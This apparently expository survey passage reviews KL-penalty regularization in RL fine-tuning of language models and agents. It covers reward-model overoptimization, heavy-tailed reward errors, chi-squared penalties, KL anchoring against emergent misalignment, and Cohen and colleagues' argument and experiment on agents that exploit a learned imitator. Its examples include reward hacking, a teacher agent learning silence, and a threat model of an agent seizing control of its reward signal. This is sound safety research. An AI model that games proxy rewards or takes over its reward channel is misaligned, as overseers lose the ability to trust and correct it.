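In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of y, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, which they consider a fault even if the scores are perfect. They conclude that RLHF works because it approximates this posterior, not because it maximizes reward.

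This reading gives β a concrete meaning when r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a random reader approves of y. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference's distribution of answers given that one reader approved. With β = 0.1, it is the distribution given that ten independent readers all approved. If the reference gives equal probability to an answer that 90 percent of readers like and one that half like, the optimum makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely as the second with β = 1, and 357 times as likely with β = 0.1.

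But a reward model gives only one estimate of an answer's quality. If that estimate is too high, setting β to 0.1 counts the error ten times, as if ten readers had independently made the same mistake.

### The same weight gives different success rates

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, as before, the optimal policy's odds of success are exp(1/β) times the reference policy's. The parcel robot's reference succeeds with probability 0.1, so its odds are 1 to 9. A success threshold of 0.9 requires odds of 9 to 1, which are 81 times as high. The weight that produces them is β = 1/ln 81, or about 0.23. The table shows the effect of this weight with other references.

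| Base success rate s | Success with β = 0.23 | β needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.46 |

A robot whose reference policy delivers one parcel in a thousand would still fail more than 90% of the time at the KL penalty weight that suited the first robot.

β is even harder to interpret when the reward is learned. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Reward model scores have no natural unit, so a β of 0.1 can be a strong penalty in one system and a weak one in another.

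### Optimizing an imperfect reward model

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so optimizing a language model too far against it may make the language model worse by people's own standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, called overoptimization, in language models of the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized language models against the proxies.

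As training went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score mostly kept climbing. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π0), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the formula

gold score = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score falls back to where it started at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL.

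They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed d(a − bd), which returns to its starting value at four times the KL of the peak. They chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment that reached 10 nats.

Better proxies made the decline less severe. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more data and more parameters both helped. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

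Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues added penalties of various weights and found that the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

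The result implies that an agent that stops once the proxy score is high enough will stop at a smaller KL with a penalty than without one. If the required score lies beyond the gold score's peak, stopping nearer the reference preserves some of the gold score. If it lies before the peak, the agent stops with less real improvement than it would have had without the penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

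### Large errors at a small distance

In these experiments the damage came at large KL, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL can be useless as a safeguard if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, suppose the error is independent of the true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Errors above t then average 1.5t. An agent raises the probability of such errors from 1/t³ to 1/√t and otherwise answers as the reference does.

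| Error threshold t | Larger errors under the reference | Larger errors under the agent | Gain in average reward | KL(π‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

As t grows, the gain in reward, about 1.5√t, increases without limit, while the KL, roughly 2.5 ln t/√t, shrinks to zero. The average true value doesn't change, because the agent selects answers only by their errors. No penalty weight helps, since with a larger β the agent only needs a larger t for the gain to exceed the penalty.

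An agent with a bounded goal has a related problem if success means scoring above a cut-off. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, then under some further conditions the average true value of the answers above the cut-off falls back to the reference's average as the cut-off rises. If the errors are light-tailed enough and the true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

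Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and the other half have a true value of 0. The table shows the share of good answers among those that score above the cut-off, first with the errors from the last example and then with errors from a standard normal distribution.

| Cut-off | Good answers, heavy-tailed errors | Good answers, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
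| 2 | 89% | 87% |
| 4 | 70% | 98% |
| 10 | 58% | 99.99% |

In the heavy-tailed case, a score of 10 is such strong evidence of a freak error that it provides little evidence of quality. The remedy, as with the volatile slot-machine arms, is to ask for a modest score with high probability.

Real reward models may be less prone to such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, including the scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models greatly overrated. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

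Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of the true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice. They suggest that dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization anyway. They point out that the extreme policies they construct are only one way to get a high reward, and that training may not find them. Capping the reward rules out such policies but can misstate the goal. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

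### Chi-squared and visited states

To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with the chi-squared divergence and apply it to the situations the agent reaches as well as to its choices. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

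A small example shows why chi-squared divergence might help. A reference policy gives poor and good answers about equally often, and once in a thousand times gives an answer that exploits a flaw in the scorer. The score and the true value of its answers have a correlation of 0.64. The last two columns show two policies that reach an average score of 1.02, one with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference and the other with the smallest possible chi-squared divergence.

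| Answer | Score | True value | Reference | Smallest KL | Smallest chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 49.9% | 57% | 87% |
| Exploits the scorer | 10 | −5 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Average score | | | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Average true value | | | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The policy with the smallest KL is worse than the reference, so it counts as reward hacking, while the policy with the smallest chi-squared divergence is much better. Minimizing KL multiplies each probability by an exponential function of the score, which strongly favours the exploit because its score is very high. Minimizing chi-squared multiplies each probability by a linear function of the score, as long as no probability reaches zero. In that case, the change in average true value is a positive multiple of the covariance between score and true value, so the average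 rises whenever the two are positively correlated.

If the reward records only success or failure, the two penalties favour the same policy, because any function of two values is linear. If the designer counts every score of at least 1 as a success and sets the success threshold p at 0.9, the policy closest to the reference that meets this threshold exploits the scorer in 0.18 percent of answers and has an average true value of 0.89. Training on a two-valued reward can still make the policy worse than the reference, but only if the reference's successes are worse on average than its failures. For that to happen in the parcel example, where a delivery is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, crossing the flower bed would have to do as much harm as ten deliveries do good.

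The chi-squared penalty also blocks the heavy-tailed policies above. The gain in average reward can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. The errors in that example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so at a divergence of 0.01 they can add at most 0.087 to the average reward. If the tails are so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, the chi-squared penalty doesn't guarantee a limit either.

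Laidlaw and colleagues turn the idea into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound becomes −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

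The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies take each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. Comparing only the actions they choose in each state can miss large changes. If an agent gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step, each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on visited states measures that drift directly. Calculating this penalty exactly isn't practical, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's and derive the penalty from its output.

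They tested the penalties on four simulated control tasks in which the proxy is easy to hack. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed, and without a penalty the cars learn to block the on-ramps to keep the motorway moving. In the glucose task, the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

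| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL of actions | KL of visits | Chi-squared of visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

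All the penalties prevented the worst results. In the glucose task, nearly all of the further improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the tomato task, switching to chi-squared made a larger difference than comparing visits. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, which a designer usually can't observe.

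Laidlaw and colleagues ran a fifth experiment on RLHF, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. Because a chat model's state is the text so far, penalizing state visits is the same as penalizing actions, so the experiment compares only chi-squared with KL. The true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. This is weak evidence for replacing KL in chat training, although agents that use tools over many steps are closer to the control tasks.

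### Penalties in current reasoning training

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty, but training on mathematics and other checkable tasks sometimes sets β to zero. A program that checks the final answer needs less protection than a learned reward model, because it doesn't become unreliable merely because the text is unfamiliar. The penalty can also slow learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO, raising its accuracy from 66.3 percent to 90.7 percent with no penalty. The gain shrank as β increased:

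- β = 0.1: 87.7 percent
- β = 0.3: 78.3 percent
- β = 1.0: 61.3 percent

The last figure is slightly below the untrained model's accuracy, and the average reward also fell. The exact optimum never has a lower average reward than the reference, so the training itself must have gone wrong at this weight.

Other developers keep a penalty because it makes training more stable. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the usual reasons, including limiting the size of updates and preventing large departures from the reference. In an ablation for *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trains a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, training stayed stable with the penalty, but the reward crashed without it. In the run without it, the probabilities computed during training had diverged from those computed when the model generated its answers. *Binary Rewards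 and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an objective with β = 0 does not include the base model and so allows forgetting, though in the experiments on forgetting described earlier, the penalty often made little difference.

Some methods apply the penalty for only part of training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with β = 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes the penalty after 80. This schedule improved accuracy by about 2 percent and slowed the loss of diversity, compared with using no penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model.

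Replacing the reference after each round weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum each time, every new reference includes the factor exp(r(y)/β), and the next round multiplies by it again. After k rounds, the result is the same as training once against the original reference with a weight of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 2.3 therefore raise the parcel robot's success rate to 90 percent, whereas one round would raise it only to about 15 percent.

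### Anchoring to an aligned model

The penalty can protect a well-behaved model from flaws in its training data as well as flaws in its reward. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer might cause it by accident.

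Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about insecure code and legal, medical and security matters. The training was supervised, with an added penalty of 0.1 times the KL from the original model. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to new questions like those used in training. The table gives the percentage of answers judged misaligned.

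| Training data | General, no penalty | General, penalty | Same kind as training, no penalty | Same kind as training, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the misalignment on general questions and made incoherent answers much rarer. Each figure comes from a single run. For the legal data, the paper elsewhere reports 3.0 instead of 2.2 at the same penalty weight.

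The last two columns show that the model also learned less from its training data. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, even though the data here was harmful advice, because the penalty would also hold back any unusual behaviour a customer wanted. To test this, they made up arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to between 30 and 38 percent on the three versions with changed symbols. With the penalty, it stayed at its starting score of 0 or 1 percent.

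A more realistic test gave the opposite result. On questions in Faroese, which the model barely knew, it scored 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it. So, as Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unclear how much the penalty interferes with real customers' tasks.

The best weight also differed between datasets. With the insecure code, a weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and left the narrow behaviour almost intact, at 50.2 percent. With the medical data, the same weight left general misalignment at 10.3 percent. A weight of 0.3 removed it completely, but cut the narrow behaviour to 6.6 percent.

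Kaczér and colleagues prefer another defence, which mixes a small amount of ordinary, well-behaved training data into the customer's data. They choose examples to which the aligned model assigns much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do, and leave out refusals. Adding 5 percent of such data cut general misalignment by 94 percent on average, and the model still learned both the narrow behaviour and the arithmetic with changed symbols. However, it gave more incoherent answers than a model trained with the KL penalty. According to other work they cite, the penalty has to stay in place, because a little further training without it is enough for the misalignment to spread.

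### Anchoring to a model that misbehaves

The penalty would preserve misalignment just as well. Suppose a developer wants to repair the model trained on bad medical advice, which gives misaligned answers to about 20 percent of general questions, and penalizes KL from that model. If the reward is 1 for an aligned answer and 0 for a misaligned one, β = 1 leaves 8.4 percent of answers misaligned, and β = 0.23 leaves 0.3 percent. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that if the reference has any chance of producing bad outputs, so does the optimum under a KL penalty, and that reducing this chance further means giving up some of the penalized reward.

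In this case, removing all the misaligned answers and keeping the proportions of the rest takes a departure of only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the reference. The difficulty is misconduct that the reward model doesn't detect. If it gives full marks to a quarter of the misaligned answers, or 5 percent of the reference's output, then as β approaches zero the optimal policy removes the other misaligned answers but raises the share of these to 5.9 percent. Weakening the penalty therefore wouldn't remove the undetected misconduct, and strengthening it would keep more of the misconduct that the reward model does detect.

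Choosing an earlier, better-behaved model as the reference would avoid this, since the penalty would pull the model away from the misconduct. The starting model matters even when β is zero, because training a model on its own answers can reinforce only behaviour it already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained language models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful recommendations. It describes training on the model's own answers as a natural safety buffer for models with good safety training, because they rarely try the harmful behaviour that such users would reward.

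## A learned imitation of a trusted person as the reference

Developers can use an earlier model directly as the reference policy, but to use a trusted person they usually have to rely on an imitation policy, a model trained to predict what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution is dangerous, because an agent can stay close to the imitation while doing things the person would never do.

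### Near the model, far from the person

Suppose the parcel robot's reference is an imitation policy, and that the person it imitates never crosses the flower bed.

| Policy | Wait | Take the path | Cross the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Imitation policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Agent with p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The imitation is excellent by the usual standard, KL(person‖imitation), which is 0.10 ln(0.10/0.09), or 0.0105 nats per episode. Someone would need to watch the person for about 285 episodes to conclude, at odds of twenty to one, that the imitation policy was not in control. The agent is 1.76 nats from the imitation policy, as before, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite because the agent sometimes crosses the bed and the person never does.

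With a perfect imitation, the agent would wait one time in ten, take the path the other nine times, and spare the flowers. Its distance from the reference would again be 1.76 nats, so a designer who monitored only that distance couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, the agent and the person can both be within ε of the reference in KL while KL(agent‖person) is infinite. In their example with two actions, the person never takes the second, while the reference and the agent both take it with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1). This can happen because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so two points close to a third can't be far from each other.

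A predictive model is trained to minimize KL(person‖model), which penalizes it heavily for ruling out things the person does, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things the person never does. Trained models therefore tend to give such actions some probability, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The extra probability would matter less if more data removed it. Cohen and colleagues study whether it does for an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every program that could be producing the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^−n, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well.

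The imitator first observes trusted people. Later, something happens for the first time, such as the agent reaching a point where its next action would probably send an email to the White House. The proof of their main theorem then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions, and add an instruction to stop imitating once the event has happened and follow a policy that comes close to maximizing the agent's utility.
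2. The new program is at most Δ bits longer. These bits describe the event, the utility function, and a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop, with a fixed amount of code to run the search. The new program's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the old one's.
3. Until the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
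4. The same is true of every program, so after the event the modified programs hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.
5. The log ratio between the two never exceeds Δ ln 2, so the near-optimal policy is at most Δ ln 2 nats from the imitator. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound.)

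If Δ is 300 bits, for example, the switch adds at most 208 nats of KL, however careful the people were and however long the agent continues afterwards. Because KL adds up step by step, the agent can also copy the imitator without adding any KL until something unprecedented happens, and then use its whole KL budget.

The theorem is informative about what a budget fails to prevent only if the budget is large enough. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, which is very little code for a search through possible policies. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small but give no figure for it, so the theorem doesn't show that 20 nats would be unsafe with an ideal imitator.

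It also does not show that near-optimal behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that separate premise from earlier work on flawed utility functions. They worry mainly about an agent that could permanently secure the highest possible reward by taking control of its reward signal away from people. The instruction to add up rewards is a very short program, so this behaviour would have a small KL divergence from the reference.

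### Why more data helps so slowly

More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but it affects the bound only through how long the event takes to describe. The more the imitator has observed, the fewer simple events remain that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues argue that the simplest new event in the last month of your life takes only slightly longer to describe than the simplest new event in your second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

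The proof works because reaching step T is always unprecedented and some very large values of T have short descriptions. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, whose exponent takes five bits to write. After a trillion steps, the next is 2^40, whose exponent takes six. A millionfold increase in data therefore lengthens the description of such an event by about one bit, which raises the bound on a near-optimal policy's distance from the reference by only 0.69 nats.

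A real network is unlikely to assign probability to the possibility that a person changes character at step 2^40. Cohen and colleagues make a more practical comparison with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't cover. It is an empirical question whether networks in such situations assign probability to as wide a range of behaviour as the ideal imitator does, and some models of human behaviour are too confident instead.

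### Total variation fails even with a perfect reference

These problems don't make total variation a better choice, because under a cap on total variation only optimal actions gain probability. Cohen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a non-optimal action had gained probability, the agent could transfer a little of that gain to an optimal one. This would increase the expected utility without increasing the total variation, so the original policy can't have been the best available.

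Suppose the robot's reference is a perfect copy of the person, and its utility is 1 for a delivery minus 0.01 for each command. Crossing the flower bed takes six commands and the path takes ten, so crossing is optimal. With a cap of 0.05 on total variation, the robot moves 5 percent of its probability from waiting to crossing the flower bed, where the person never goes. With a finite KL budget instead, it never crosses the bed. A finite KL budget no longer rules out crossing when the reference is a learned model that gives it some probability.

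### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of the argument on a real network, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model they described as nearly state of the art. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's side and the agent wrote the teacher's, with the base Mixtral model as its reference. Each time the student finished a reply, the classifier DistilBERT rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received the rating as a reward between 0 and 1. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, or pieces of words.

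They first tried the weighted form, with a fixed penalty on each token's KL, but couldn't find a penalty weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the budget form into the agent. For each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use. The software then mixes the agent's preferred distribution with the base model's so that the token's KL matches the chosen amount, if possible. During the first half of training, they raised the budget from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

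With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. DistilBERT rates an empty reply from the student as neutral, so a silent exchange earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the episode. Both changes increased the KL divergence mainly at the start. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL. Similarly, the policy in the theorem's proof adds KL when it switches behavior and little afterwards.

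With 10 nats, the agent couldn't afford the change of spacing or make the silence reliable. It still moved towards silence, with moderate success.

An agent that always does what its reference does in one episode out of n is ln n nats away from it. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows an agent to always do something the base model does once in about 22,000 episodes, and a limit of 20 nats allows something it does once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent is further than 10 nats from the people whose writing trained the model. They acknowledge that their figure for teachers is a guess and isn't based on a count from the training data.

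They also asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first-named agent's transcript, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

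A larger budget made the teacher worse and simpler. The results come from three agents with a budget of 20 nats and three with a budget of 10. A fourth 10-nat agent earned much less reward than the others, and Cohen and colleagues discarded it as insufficiently optimized. Discarding it is defensible in a study of strong optimization, but the 10-nat results therefore describe only successful training runs.

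Cohen and colleagues state that the experiment does not verify one step of their argument, the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was probably near-optimal here, but its simplicity did not come from being near-optimal. They also consider the base model and the training too weak to validate the theorem directly. The experiment doesn't vary the amount of training data or introduce an unprecedented event. It does show that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small, which they think helps explain reward overoptimization.

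These results date from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in July 2025 with the same claims in its abstract. One claim is that all current cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. That no longer fits practice. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that training on verifiable rewards has different best practices, and, as described earlier, some developers leave the penalty out. The theorem doesn't depend on how common the penalty is. Repeating the experiment with a much stronger base model and stronger training would test the theorem better than the original experiment did.

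### Counting KL by the episode or by the token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The teacher's empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. They advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

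*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes that the total KL divergence is the expected sum over tokens. An average of 0.04 nats per token comes to about 10 nats over 256 tokens, but 4,000 nats over 100,000 tokens of an agent's work. That is far more than the 208 nats that a 300-bit switch would need.

Averaging the penalty over tokens still has practical advantages. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty on the total grows with the length of the answer, so it can favour short answers. A fixed β on the total then acts like a weight of β times the number of tokens on the average, which makes β harder to tune across datasets. For a model that answers questions in a few hundred tokens, the bias towards short answers may well be the bigger problem. For an agent that works for days, an average is a poor safeguard, because long stretches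 of ordinary behaviour can hide one large departure.

The choice also affects which tokens training discourages. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a sequence-level penalty counts all the divergence that follows a token against that token, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence. The token-level version therefore penalizes a token less for leading the conversation somewhere strange. With the silent teacher, even the sequence-level version would add little, because hardly any divergence follows the switch.

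A commenter on the LessWrong page for the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues suggests measuring KL at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole conversation. The commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through small changes. A silent teacher might well look odd in summary, but the KL between two distributions of summaries can't exceed the KL between the distributions of transcripts they summarize. An agent within 10 nats of the imitation policy on transcripts is therefore also within 10 nats on summaries. The idea could help only if summaries had a tighter budget or a more reliable reference.

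### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the limit on KL and changing the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed a suitable one, which chooses each action as follows:

1. Weigh every candidate model of the person by its prior weight and by how well it has predicted the person's choices.
2. Keep the leading models. A model stays if its weight is at least a small fraction f of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it.
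3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose.

For the parcel robot, suppose two equally credible models remain and the first is correct.

| Policy | Wait | Take the path | Cross the flower bed | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (correct) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
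| Second model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

The ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two models and so produces the imitation policy from the start of this section. The pessimistic imitator never crosses the bed, and it asks for help in one episode out of fifty.

As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the former also limits the latter. If the robot delivers by the path nine times in ten and otherwise waits, its KL is 1.96 nats from the pessimistic imitator and 1.76 nats from the person. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an agent with a finite KL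 from the imitator never does it either.

To keep the correct model in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer must set f below δ times that model's starting weight. For example, if the starting weight is one in a million and δ is 0.01, f must be below one in a hundred million.

Taking the lowest probability defeats the construction in the theorem. Programs that stop imitating people after a new event still have some weight, but they can't make strange actions more likely. They can only make ordinary actions less likely, which makes the imitator ask for help.

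The imitator would be useless if it kept asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking, cubed and summed over all time, has a finite expected value, so requests must become rare. But the bound on that expected value is very large, about 7 × 10^31 with three actions, a starting weight of one in a million and f = 10^−8.

A simulation went much better. In it, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator considers 531,441 models of how she chooses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which brought a client request, the imitator asked her 487 times on average. Clients would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

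Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events the person makes very unlikely stay unlikely when the imitator acts, but the bound is again weak. With three actions, a starting weight of one half, f = 0.01 and a single step, it falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only for events that the person would cause less than about once in 10^245 tries. The guarantee about an agent's KL doesn't rely on this bound, but it does require the correct model of the person to be among the candidates, an assumption that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts.

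The results on how often the imitator asks also concern an imitator that acts on its own. An agent that uses the imitator as a reference while pursuing a goal may steer into situations where the person has rarely acted, and the imitator would probably have to ask more often there.

### Approximations and relatives

Cohen and colleagues have not tested their remedy, because it is still unclear how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. One could train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant explanations of the person's behaviour. Networks trained on the same records could easily share a mistake.

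They also admit that any such limit could hold back a highly capable agent, and they aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman". Another LessWrong commenter objects that people can judge outcomes well beyond what they could bring about themselves. Someone might reasonably reward an agent for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would have taken. The same objection applies to quantilizers. The pessimistic imitator can only ask for help, which is of little use if the person doesn't know how to cure malaria.

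Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable when mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step of its lifetime. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost surely cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts alone if its situation is similar to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks.

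Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar kind of pessimism to a group of existing models, some of which may be malicious. The designer states that some number *s* of the models are safe, without having to know which. The algorithm draws an answer from a random model and computes the probability each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it declines to answer.

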